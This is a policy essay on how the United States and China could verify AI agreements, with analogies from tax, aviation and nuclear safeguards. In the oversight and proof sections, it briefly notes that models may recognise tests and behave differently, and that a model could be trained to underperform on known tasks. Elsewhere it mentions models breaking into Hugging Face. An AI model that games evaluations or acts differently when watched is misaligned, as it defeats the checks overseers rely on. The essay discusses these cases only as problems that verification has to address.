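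The United States and China are negotiating over AI incidents while competing over models and restricting each other's access to technology, so neither "cooperative" nor "fragmented" alone describes the present situation well. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could show progress by specifying who will answer the incident channel and what must be reported through it.

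## How could states check that others keep their commitments?

When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this problem the "assurance dilemma". Two governments can both prefer an agreement to an uncontrolled race and still refuse to sign one, because neither knows whether the other will keep its word. Verification gives each government ways to check whether the other is keeping its commitments.

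### Turning an aim into claims that inspectors can check

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) examines how governments can turn goals for AI into "concrete, checkable claims". Suppose two governments promise that no model above a stated capability will be released without an agreed test. Inspectors can't check this promise as it stands, because the governments could disagree about what almost every word in it means.

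States first have to specify which capability their agreement covers. They might choose hacking, and set the threshold at completing half of 40 agreed tasks without human help. But nobody knows whether a model meets that threshold until it is tested, so the agreement also needs a trigger that applies earlier. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments use the amount of computing in training for this purpose because a model's capabilities often become known only after training. States could require developers to declare every training run above 10^26 operations and test each resulting model on the hacking tasks.

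"Release" also needs a definition. If it meant only offering a model to customers, it would leave out models that a company is still testing or uses only internally, such as the two that broke into Hugging Face.

Finally, the governments have to agree on the test. For models above the line, specialists might spend two weeks trying to get past the safeguards, and the model would fail if they obtained help with a real attack. The agreement would have to say what tools they could use and who would choose the tasks. The promise then becomes three claims:

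- Developers in each country declared every training run above 10^26 operations.
- Every declared model above the line took the agreed test, and the reported result is true.
- The model that customers now use is the one that took the test.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends narrow claims like these, which developers can support without handing over a model's weights or training data. But all three claims can be true even if the governments don't achieve their aim. For example, a developer could obey the agreement and still release a model that helps people make biological weapons, because the agreed test covers only hacking.

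The November understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI would be harder to turn into precise claims. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles.

Governments must also want the checks. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, discusses a US–China agreement under which developers must declare large training runs and accept monitoring of them. Both countries could plausibly want this if they expect AI development to continue, if neither thinks a small temporary lead would bring a lasting monopoly, and if they would lose more from having to respond to a surprise than they would gain from secrecy. A government that believes a large lead would be decisive has a strong reason to cheat. Verification can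 make cheating riskier, but it doesn't remove that reason.

### Oversight-based verification

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Oversight-based verification relies on people. For the hacking test, an inspector could visit the developer and watch its staff load the model, run the 40 tasks and record the score. Others could read internal records, interview employees and follow up whistleblowers' reports. The inspector would see the model's answers and some documents, but the weights would stay on the company's computers.

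Inspectors could come from the home regulator, a private auditor or a foreign government. A rival government is more likely to believe its own inspectors, but the host is more likely to fear that they will steal secrets. The least intrusive option is to let developers report on themselves. The United Nations science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

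Inspectors can miss a lot even with full access to a building. A person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A developer could load a weaker model for the hacking test, and the inspector might not notice. The test could also mislead, since models sometimes recognise tests and behave differently. MIRI, an American research institute that works on AI risk, describes evaluating the capabilities of frontier models as difficult in its *Summary* (2026), although evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed progress.

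Oversight is the approach closest to ready, because national AI institutes already test models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that many ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them. Such access helps allies more than it helps the United States and China, because rivals often refuse inspections for fear of exposing military secrets.

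If a country refuses to admit inspectors, others can still check some of its commitments. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs or data centres, and some of these methods need little or no access to the suspected country. Satellites and spies, for example, may find an undeclared data centre, but they can rarely establish whether a model took a hacking test. An agreement could also make refusing inspectors a violation, so that other members could respond without proving what the country was hiding.

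### Proof-based verification

In proof-based verification, a foreign regulator relies on cryptography or secure hardware instead of an inspector's word. The developer calculates a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short number that changes if anyone alters the weights. A protected part of a chip then runs the hacking test and signs a statement that the model with this fingerprint completed, say, 23 of the 40 tasks. The regulator can check the signature from abroad. After release, the chips that serve customers sign statements containing the fingerprint of the model they are running, and the regulator checks that it matches the tested model's fingerprint.

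The regulator sees the score and the fingerprint but not the weights. Ben Harack writes in Lawfare that, in general, one party can run agreed code on its private data and show the result to another party, who can be certain that the first party used the right code and data. The same method can protect the tester's hacking tasks. If the developer saw them in advance, it could train the model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. With secure hardware, the tester can load the tasks and the developer can load the weights without either seeing what the other loaded.

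Some of this technology already exists. The Oxford group reports that confidential computing, which isolates data inside a chip while the chip processes it, is available on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. It works on a limited scale for computations that are not very sensitive. Harack also cites a pilot project by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Verifying the most sensitive computations would require large investments in data-centre security.

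A signature is only as trustworthy as the chip that produced it. Chinese officials might suspect that an American chip has a back door, and American officials might suspect that its Chinese owner has tampered with it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding this problem by recording the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, without needing a processor that both sides trust. The verifier then checks that the developer could not have altered the record and that the developer's claims fit the evidence.

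Software updates complicate the test because each change to the weights produces a new fingerprint. A developer that updates its model every week would have to repeat the test each time unless the governments agreed to exempt minor changes. Even a perfect proof about one model provides no information about a second model that the developer never declared.

Some Chinese experts also support technical proof. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls for rigorous tests before release and for records that reveal tampering. Dong notes that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data, but accepts that verification cannot remove politics from AI safety.

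### Infrastructure-based verification

The claim that developers declared every large training run is the hardest to check, because it requires evidence that no undeclared runs took place. Inspectors can look for such runs by monitoring the chips, data centres, electricity and network connections that a large run needs. They can learn where the equipment is and roughly how much computing it does, while developers can keep the content of the computations secret.

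Checks on AI chips may be available soonest. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that governments could introduce within about a year. These check whether chips are still in an authorised place, whether their buyers and users are legitimate, and whether anyone is using them for a prohibited purpose. The US export-control agency, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out the checks. The methods are meant to enforce American export controls, but they could also help monitor an international agreement.

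States can check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 km away. A slower reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may have moved or the network may be busy. Belfield describes a similar way to detect undeclared work, in which an auditor sends a difficult calculation to a randomly chosen chip. If the answer is late, the chip may be busy with a secret training run.

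Inspectors can detect large-scale tampering by examining a small random sample of chips. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and its owner has tampered with the monitoring equipment on 5% of them. An inspector who examines 60 chips at random has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one with tampered equipment. If the owner tampers with only 0.1%, the chance falls to 6%, but those 100 chips are far too few to train a frontier model.

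This works only at data centres that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an analysis showing that a hidden facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips is detectable. The paper acknowledges that this figure comes from a single analysis, that the smallest detectable facility is unknown and that researchers have not studied active concealment enough.

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a facility with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If a better training method produced the same hacking ability with a tenth of the computing, a facility with 1,000 chips could finish in the same time. The smaller facility might escape detection, and its owner would not have to declare the run.

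For a promise about a fixed capability, the agreement's threshold would therefore have to fall as algorithms became more efficient. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggested 10^24 operations as an example and said that regulators would need to adjust it for this reason. Belfield instead expected the usual threshold of 10^26 to rise, so that it would apply only to a few frontier models. Each time the threshold fell, more developers and smaller data centres would come under inspection. Even an imperfect system could give governments time to strengthen their defences, because small hidden projects would usually reach the capability later than the largest companies.

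The Oxford group concludes that, with serious effort, governments could within a few years verify rules on AI development and deployment in large data centres. One possible system would combine simple monitoring devices in existing data centres with a separate data centre that both sides had inspected. This second site could repeat a sample of the recorded work to check that it matched the developer's declaration, without revealing the data to either government. In June 2026, MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposed a system that rival countries could quickly add to their existing data centres. These are still designs, and no pair of rival governments uses one.

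### Combining methods and preparing early

Every method will sometimes flag an innocent developer. Suppose that one data centre in 100 hides a large training run, and that a method detects 90% of hidden runs but also flags 5% of innocent sites. Only 15% of its alarms would be correct. If a second, independent method with the same error rates flagged the same site, the chance of a real violation would rise to about 77%. This is a good reason to follow Amodo's advice to combine technical checks with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

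Governments can begin this work before they agree on any limits. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends developing affordable, secure ways to check chips without exposing private data. It also recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once there is political will. In the hacking example, the United States and China could begin with one declared data centre each and a model that neither considers sensitive.

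Rivals can also develop verification tools together, which makes it easier for both sides to trust the tools. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested ways to measure nuclear explosions at each other's sites. In August 2026, the American think tank IFP recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together.

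### Certifying governments instead of companies

Verification also needs institutions that set the test, send the inspectors and decide what happens to violators. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify governments and leave them to supervise companies. In the hacking example, the organisation would check that a country's law forbids releasing untested models and that its regulator has the staff and legal powers to stop such a release. The organisation would not normally examine the models itself.

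Leading regulators would first share their methods and help other countries set up similar agencies. A group of like-minded governments would then create the organisation and agree on minimum standards. These could require licences for large models, for the companies that train them and for data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips. Licensed data centres would have to refuse computing power to unlicensed developers. Small countries that could not afford a specialised regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies.

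Members would enforce the standards through trade. They would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to those countries. A stronger version would require every member to adopt these restrictions as a condition of its own certification. Punishment would then be the default, which would help because governments often hesitate to punish a violator when they can leave the cost to others. But if a major market left, other members might leave too.

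The design protects secrets fairly well because American and Chinese officials would each inspect their own country's companies. Some risk remains, since the organisation's experts may need to understand the latest training methods to write good standards. However, a government that wants its companies to win has a reason to overlook their violations, and the certifiers would see only its regulator's work. The certifiers could reduce this problem by demanding signed test results with fingerprints for a random sample of models.

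The import ban would be difficult to enforce. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Tracing every product designed with the help of an uncertified model would be harder still. A ban on selling access to such models would be narrower and much easier to enforce.

### An AI agency and a chip agreement

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would be closer to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would set standards, help spread the benefits of AI and monitor companies and data centres itself. It would develop in five phases:

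1. National AI institutes test the next generation of frontier models.
2. They share data and agree on methods through their network.
3. Governments turn these methods into common safeguards at AI summits.
4. Officials compare companies' publications with the rules and try out remote monitoring.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres on a trial basis.

The first two phases are partly under way, since the institutes have run joint tests. The third has stalled because the summits still produce voluntary pledges. In the hacking example, the institutes could develop a common test now, but nobody could require a developer to take it before a release.

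A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to accept the agency. The agreement's members would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record every transfer in a registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies. They would then track who was responsible for each chip and carry out random audits. Later, they would require security features on the chips, such as location checks. Finally, they would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to countries that did not comply with the agency's safeguards. A country that refused inspectors would be left with its old chips, which soon become uncompetitive.

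Belfield argues that only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to agree at the start, because their companies dominate the most important stages of chip production. But the agreement would encourage smuggling, more efficient algorithms and rival chip industries, and countries outside it might resent a system controlled by a few rich states. Belfield replies that American chip controls already create these problems, while the agreement would at least let a country regain access to chips by complying.

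The proposal assumes that more computing power will keep driving AI progress, and Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker otherwise. As AI systems use more computing power to produce each answer, a limit on training becomes less informative, but control over chips remains important.

Including China is a bigger difficulty. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it, partly because China objects to the chip controls and Western countries fear espionage. Such an agency could verify the hacking promise among allies, but it could not reassure the American government about Chinese developers or the Chinese government about American ones.

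### A framework convention

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general aims and leaves the details to later agreements, called protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 paper by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues for the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes one for AI. Governments would first agree on shared aims and principles and set up regular meetings. They could then negotiate each protocol separately, so a dispute about sharing the profits from AI would not have to delay rules on safety.

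Under the proposed safety protocol, governments would prevent unacceptably dangerous AI in the territory they control, enforce common standards and cooperate with verification. Systems with negligible risk would face no common restrictions, and those with manageable risk would need a licence. Developers could build and run more dangerous systems only in a joint international laboratory, and nobody could develop the most dangerous ones until adequate safeguards existed.

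A model above the line in the hacking example might need a licence that required an independent test. If its risk were higher, only the joint laboratory could run it, so the developer could not release it. The classification would therefore matter a great deal to the developer, and a government could easily dispute it because capability tests are still unreliable. The paper proposes a scientific commission to advise on such questions, a council to make the political decisions and a body to settle disputes.

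The convention would be relatively easy to start because governments could sign it without accepting any inspections, but they could then never agree on a useful protocol. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, suggest a hybrid with a wide scope that starts with some specific obligations on issues where governments already agree. Incident warnings might be a good candidate for an early obligation, now that the United States and China have agreed in principle to a channel for them.

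| Design | Members needed to start | Trust needed to start | Trust needed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | A small group of like-minded states; most large markets for strong pressure | Moderate: members rely on each other's regulators | High if rivals join, because each regulator supervises its own companies |
| International AI agency | A few countries with AI institutes | Low: they share test methods | High: inspectors enter data centres |
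| Chip agreement | Five chip-producing countries | Moderate: they share records of chip transfers | High: buyers depend on them for fair access |
| Framework convention | A core group of governments | Low: they agree on principles | Very high: rivals share a laboratory |

The agency and the convention are the easiest to start, but their first steps would verify very little. With only five members, the chip agreement would put real pressure on developers, though more by coercing China than by cooperating with it. Certification may suit rivals best in the long run because neither side would have to let the other's inspectors into its companies, but it would still need technical proof to be convincing.

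### When a foreign regulator's report becomes evidence

Domestic law can already make a developer test its model and report the result. Verification gives officials in other countries a reason to believe that report. Suppose that 80% of models would pass an honest test, and that a regulator protecting its country's companies reports passes for those models and for half of the rest. About 11% of the reported passes would then be false. If verification cut the share of failing models reported as passes from half to 5%, only about 1% of the reported passes would be false.

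A Kenyan regulator that received such a report could check the signature on the result and confirm that the model on sale in Nairobi had the same fingerprint as the one tested. It would not need its own testing laboratory or access to the weights. The EU could use the same evidence to approve a model without repeating the test, or to restrict a model that failed.

Someone still has to act on the evidence. *How to Catch a GPU* covers how to detect a violation but not what response would deter one. If a developer released a model that had failed the hacking test, its own government could fine it or order it to withdraw the model. If that government refused, others could block the model from their markets or stop selling chips to the developer. Verified evidence would make it easier for them to agree to do this.

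## What do tax, aviation and nuclear oversight show about partial cooperation?

Rival governments have not yet tried these designs on AI, but they have supervised each other's banks, airlines and nuclear plants for decades. Some countries joined those systems early, some late and some never, so researchers can see what happens when only some countries take part. Bank secrecy is the closest comparison to AI, because money crosses borders as easily as software and economists have measured where it went.

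### Bank secrecy before automatic exchange

Hiding money in a foreign bank only helps someone evade tax if the tax office at home doesn't find out. In April 2009 the G20 governments threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, and the G20 declared the era of bank secrecy over.

The treaties were weaker than that suggests. Almost a third of those signed in 2009 were between two havens and did not help other countries. The treaties also required countries to share information only on request, and the tax authority asking had to name a taxpayer and show good grounds for suspicion. The United States made 894 requests under all its treaties from 2006 to 2010, although a single Swiss bank had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

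Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, used confidential quarterly figures on deposits in 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011 to measure how depositors responded to treaties. The figures were broken down by the depositor's country, so they could compare, for example, the change in French deposits in Switzerland after the two countries signed a treaty with the change for pairs of countries without a treaty. A treaty reduced deposits by about 11%. Some deposits belong to companies that had no reason to react, so if tax evaders owned half of the deposits, theirs fell by roughly 22%.

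Most of this money moved to other havens instead of being repatriated. Each additional treaty that a country signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2% in havens that had no treaty with it, and did not raise them in havens that did. OECD countries had signed six on average, which implies a rise of about 7% in the uncovered havens. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the OECD's standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. In a secretly taped conversation, a French wealth manager advised a client to move $160 million out of Switzerland to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France.

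Deposits between banks, which play no part in personal tax evasion, did not react to the treaties. This makes it more likely that the treaties, rather than the financial crisis, caused the changes. The evidence that money shifted is less robust than the evidence that it left, because Johannesen and Zucman could no longer detect shifting once they allowed for separate yearly shocks to every country and every haven. But if money did shift, this was an almost pure case of leakage, and it benefited the havens that cooperated least.

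### Automatic exchange and the countries outside it

The Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014, lets tax authorities receive data on their residents' foreign accounts without first suspecting the owners of evasion. Banks must identify accounts that belong to foreigners and report the balances and income every year to the local tax authority, which passes the data to the owner's country. Exchanges began in 2017. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026) reports that 125 tax administrations were taking part by 2025, including those of the main havens. The United States, the world's largest financial centre, has not joined.

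*Hidden Treasures* (Beer, Coelho and Leduc, 2019) estimated that automatic exchange cut foreign-owned deposits in havens by 25% on average, much more than exchange on request did. Two other studies also looked at places outside the system. *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) followed the deposits of EU and OECD residents until late 2017, and *Automatic for the (tax) people* (Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz, 2023) used data up to 2019 that separate households from companies.

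| Study | Agreement and deposits | Change in participating havens | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johannesen and Zucman | On request; all depositors except banks | −11% | +1.2% per further treaty, in havens without one |
| Casi and colleagues | Automatic; all depositors from the EU and OECD | −11.9% | +10.9% in the United States |
| Bénétrix and colleagues | Automatic; households only | −28.5%, or about −14% after allowing for shifting | +7.6% in havens that stayed out |

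The two figures for households show how partial membership can make a policy look better than it is. The larger one compares havens that joined with havens that had not. When a depositor moves money from a haven that joined to one that had not, the gap between the two groups grows by twice the amount moved, although no money has left the havens as a group. Bénétrix and colleagues also found that a new agreement had more effect when a larger share of a country's offshore deposits was already covered, so each new member made the existing agreements more valuable.

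In the study by Casi and colleagues, deposits in the United States rose by about $60 billion and deposits in the havens fell by about $46 billion. These figures come from separate comparisons, so they don't prove that the same people moved the same money. But the American increase began when the standard took effect in most other countries, as one would expect if depositors were looking for a place it didn't cover.

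Deposits are an imperfect measure of tax evasion because people can leave their money abroad and start declaring it. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) measured evasion more directly by linking the roughly 650,000 account reports that Denmark receives each year to Danes' tax and wealth records. It also compared the transfers Danes received from their own accounts in havens with transfers from other people's accounts there, such as wages. The two moved together until 2012. After governments announced the new system, transfers from people's own accounts rose by 150% relative to the others, and almost all of the increase came from the richest 1%.

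The study estimates that automatic exchange reduced Denmark's offshore tax gap by about 70%. Owners brought home about 40% of the wealth that they would otherwise have hidden, and they now declare another 20%. The tax authority can see another 10% but would need audits to tax it, so that part of the reduction is only potential. About 30% remains hidden. When Danes moved money to or from their own foreign accounts, the foreign bank sent no report in nearly 30% of cases.

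Denmark has a well-funded tax authority, and other countries may do worse. Boas, Collin and colleagues estimate in *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?* that the standard covers between 38% and 93% of offshore wealth in the countries with the most detailed data. The standard's effect also depends on enforcement. Research that Parrinello summarises found that people brought home up to 73% more money from havens that enforced the standard strongly, but no more than before from havens that enforced it weakly. Some evaders switched to assets the standard did not cover, and about 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British property.

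The countries outside the system are often poor countries that would like the information. A country normally has to supply data to receive it, and many tax authorities lack the staff and technology to supply any. Godar and Vergara (2026), in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*, calculate that automatic exchange covers almost all the offshore wealth of Europeans and North Americans but misses 37% of the offshore wealth of people in sub-Saharan Africa and 48% for people in the Middle East and North Africa. An AI agreement that shared test results only with governments able to produce their own would probably exclude many of the same countries.

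The United States is outside for the opposite reason. It is powerful enough to stay out and get information from foreign banks through its own law. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 imposes a withholding tax on foreign banks that do not report their American customers. Almost all foreign banks now report, since few international banks can do without American investments. The United States sends much less information back. Noked warns in *Should the United States Adopt CRS?* that this one-sided approach could lead to a clash with the EU.

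Automatic exchange worked largely because it covered most of the places where money could go. An AI agreement would need far fewer members, since most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. But if the United States stayed out, as it did with the tax standard, the agreement would miss most of the activity it was meant to supervise.

Tax oversight also relies on banks to report on their customers, whereas the frontier AI laws mostly rely on developers to report on themselves. Parrinello describes a similar weakness in the tax system, where some account owners control the firm that is supposed to report on them. For AI, the closest equivalent of a bank is a cloud company that reports which customers rent large amounts of computing power. Such reports would not cover developers that own their data centres.

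### Aviation: access in return for good oversight

International flights have to land in another country, which gives governments a form of control over foreign airlines that they lack over most websites. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets common safety standards and audits whether each government can enforce them on its own airlines. By January 2025, ICAO had conducted audits or related checks in 187 countries, which oversee 99% of international air traffic.

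ICAO does not control access to any country's airspace, but the United States uses ICAO's standards to decide which foreign airlines may expand service there. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses the safety authority of any country whose airlines want to fly to the United States or carry passengers under a US airline's flight code. A country that meets the standards is rated Category 1. If it falls to Category 2, US airlines must immediately stop sharing codes with its carriers, and those carriers can't expand their US services, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. The system is similar to the jurisdictional certification that Trager and colleagues proposed for AI, because it rates the government rather than individual airlines. This gives a careful airline with a weak regulator good reason to lobby for a better one.

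Under the FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022), some restrictions now start before a country is downgraded. Once the FAA notifies a country that it has safety concerns and will reassess it, the country's airlines can't expand their direct flights or code-shares, and the FAA stops accepting approvals from the country's aviation authority under mutual agreements. If the country is downgraded to Category 2, the FAA gives it a plan for correcting the problems.

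In the early assessments, two-thirds of the authorities had deficiencies. By 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1, which the FAA presents as broad evidence that the programme works. This is encouraging, but some of the rise may come from countries leaving the list, because the agency removes them after two years without relevant flights or cooperation. Suppose 20 of 30 countries fail at first, then 10 of them improve and the other 10 give up on the American market. Once those last 10 are removed, every rated country passes, although a third of the original group is no safer.

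The evidence on accidents has a similar weakness. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ICAO reported that countries with better audit scores tended to have lower accident rates, but richer countries can afford both better regulators and newer aircraft. IATA, the airline industry's association, runs a separate audit of airlines, and in 2025 those on its register had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. Some of that gap probably exists because safer airlines are more willing to be audited. These figures are consistent with oversight saving lives, but they do not show how many it saves.

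The penalty works because most countries need access to the American market more than the United States needs their airlines. The EU could impose a similar condition on AI by barring commercial models from countries without a competent regulator. That might persuade a country with one ambitious developer and few domestic customers to set one up. It would put less pressure on the United States or China, which have large markets of their own, and none on a developer that publishes its weights for free.

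Aviation is also easier to regulate than AI because regulators largely agree on what makes an aircraft safe and can count crashes per million flights. A government might accept a dangerous AI model to stay ahead of its rivals, but unsafe airliners would give it no such advantage.

### Nuclear safeguards: what inspectors can count

Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Most members promise not to build nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. Checking is easier because a bomb needs a minimum amount of material that is hard to make. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one weapon. Inspectors can weigh material, seal containers and compare the amounts with a country's records.

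Iraq showed the limits of this method. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha and confirmed that the declared reactor fuel was still there. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, both in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites it had never declared. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it also planned to take the inspected fuel for a bomb before the inspectors could raise the alarm. The inspectors had checked Iraq's declaration correctly, but the declaration left out most of the weapons programme. They uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the war and the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

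The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement. A country under the protocol must also declare activities such as uranium mining, certain research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, often with only 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Even without the full protocol, such samples revealed enriched uranium in 2003 at an Iranian workshop where Iran had denied enriching any. More than 140 countries now apply the protocol. In other countries, the IAEA can generally confirm only that the declared material is where it should be.

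Even when inspectors detect a violation, governments may fail to stop it. In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium did not match the country's account of how it had been made. North Korea refused the special inspections that could have settled the matter, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Governments had 14 years' warning before the test, but neither negotiations nor the sanctions that came later stopped the programme.

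India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to restrict sales, and later required most buyers to accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear activities. In 2008 they exempted India, which the United States wanted as a partner. As with American bank secrecy, a country that was important enough faced a weaker penalty for staying out.

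It is hard to say how many countries the inspection system has kept from building nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and nine have them today. But some countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead, so inspections can't account for the whole difference.

Like uranium, the advanced chips used for frontier AI can be counted, and only a few companies make them. However, the comparison weakens over time because the computing needed to reach a given AI capability falls every year, while the amount of material needed for a simple bomb has changed little since 1945. Nuclear inspectors can also find traces of uranium after the equipment has gone, whereas a finished training run leaves no such residue in the building and the resulting model fits on a few storage drives.

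The treaty's bargain would also be a poor model for AI. It lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and requires full inspections only of the others. An AI agreement on the same terms would require inspections of countries that do not yet have frontier developers and exempt the United States and China, where most of the immediate danger is.

### Copying and the small number of developers

Money moved from Switzerland to Singapore leaves the Swiss account, but a developer that sends a model abroad still has the original, and anyone who receives the weights can make more copies. Partial coverage can therefore achieve less for AI than for tax. If nine of ten equally large havens report their accounts and no money moves, tax authorities can see 90% of the hidden wealth. But if nine of ten developers withhold a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and the tenth publishes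 an equally capable one, the nine have mainly delayed access to that capability. Covering nine of ten developers is still very useful against dangers that arise inside a company, such as losing control of a model during testing.

Copying matters less before a model is finished. Moving a bank deposit takes minutes, but building a large data centre usually takes years and needs scarce chips. Governments therefore have more time to respond to a developer moving its training abroad than the tax authorities had to respond to moving deposits in 2009. This favours checks during development over attempts to recall a model after its weights have spread.

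There are few frontier developers, which makes them easier to monitor than the owners of millions of foreign bank accounts but also makes each of their home governments harder to replace or overrule. The G20 could threaten Guernsey with sanctions, and the FAA can restrict the airlines of a country that depends on American passengers. No outside group has that kind of power over both the United States and China, so an agreement that includes both would have to leave each better off than it expects to be without one.

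## Which state and private actors must oversight cover?

An agreement that suited both the United States and China would still have to specify whom it covers. The frontier AI laws mostly address companies that train models and offer them to customers. But a military can build a dangerous system without selling it, and a third party can remove the safeguards from a published model.

The table shows how existing rules apply to the main groups that can create or reduce frontier risk. The EU entries are based on the act's list of whom it applies to, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. The state entries are based on the New York State Senate's text and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California act in an online archive of AI laws.

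| Actor | Effect on risk | EU AI Act | California and New York acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military and security agencies | Can build or use dangerous systems in secret | Excludes purely military, defence and security systems | Exclude risks from lawful federal activity |
| Frontier developers | Decide how to train, test and release a model | Applies once they put a model on the market | Apply above 10^26 training operations |
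| Cloud providers | Can notice or refuse a large training run | Does not list them | No duties |
| Publishers of open-weight models | Put a model permanently beyond recall | Applies to them as model providers | Apply as for other developers |
| People who modify those models | Can remove safeguards or add abilities | May apply if they market the result | Mostly do not apply |
| Auditors | Can find what a developer missed or hid | Does not list them | Require no audit |
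| Business users | Decide what a model may control | Applies to them as "deployers" | No duties |

### Military and national-security AI

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by private contractors or government bodies. *Recital 24*, an explanatory note in the Act, gives two main reasons for this exclusion: national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and public international law is a more appropriate framework for regulating lethal force.

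Whether the act applies depends on how a system is used, so the same software can be covered in one case and exempt in another. If police borrow an army's surveillance system to follow suspects, the act applies and the police must make sure the system complies. If the army buys a civilian translation program, the act applies to the company's civilian sales but not to the army's use. *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security is hard to separate in practice from public security, which the act does cover. A system that looks for bombs in a railway station could serve either purpose. The same post argues that the exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law, so a court might eventually narrow it.

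The exclusion refers to AI systems, while the duties for frontier developers apply to general-purpose models. A developer that sells one model to both the public and a defence ministry therefore keeps its duties for that model. A ministry that trained a model only for itself would probably have no such duties even without the exclusion, because they begin when a provider puts a model on the EU market. The act also leaves out most research, testing and development before that point, whoever does it.

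The Council of Europe's AI convention (Council of Europe, 2024) excludes national defence entirely. A country may also decline to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, but those activities must still respect human rights law and the country's democratic institutions. An intelligence agency that used AI to spy on opposition politicians would therefore have trouble relying on the national security exemption. That exemption applies whatever type of entity does the work, according to Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), which also criticises the convention's unclear duties for private companies. Each country declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures".

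California and New York exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. If a lawful American military operation used a frontier model and killed 60 people, the developer would not normally have to report the deaths. The exclusion does not mention foreign governments, so the risk of a foreign army misusing a model still falls under the definition.

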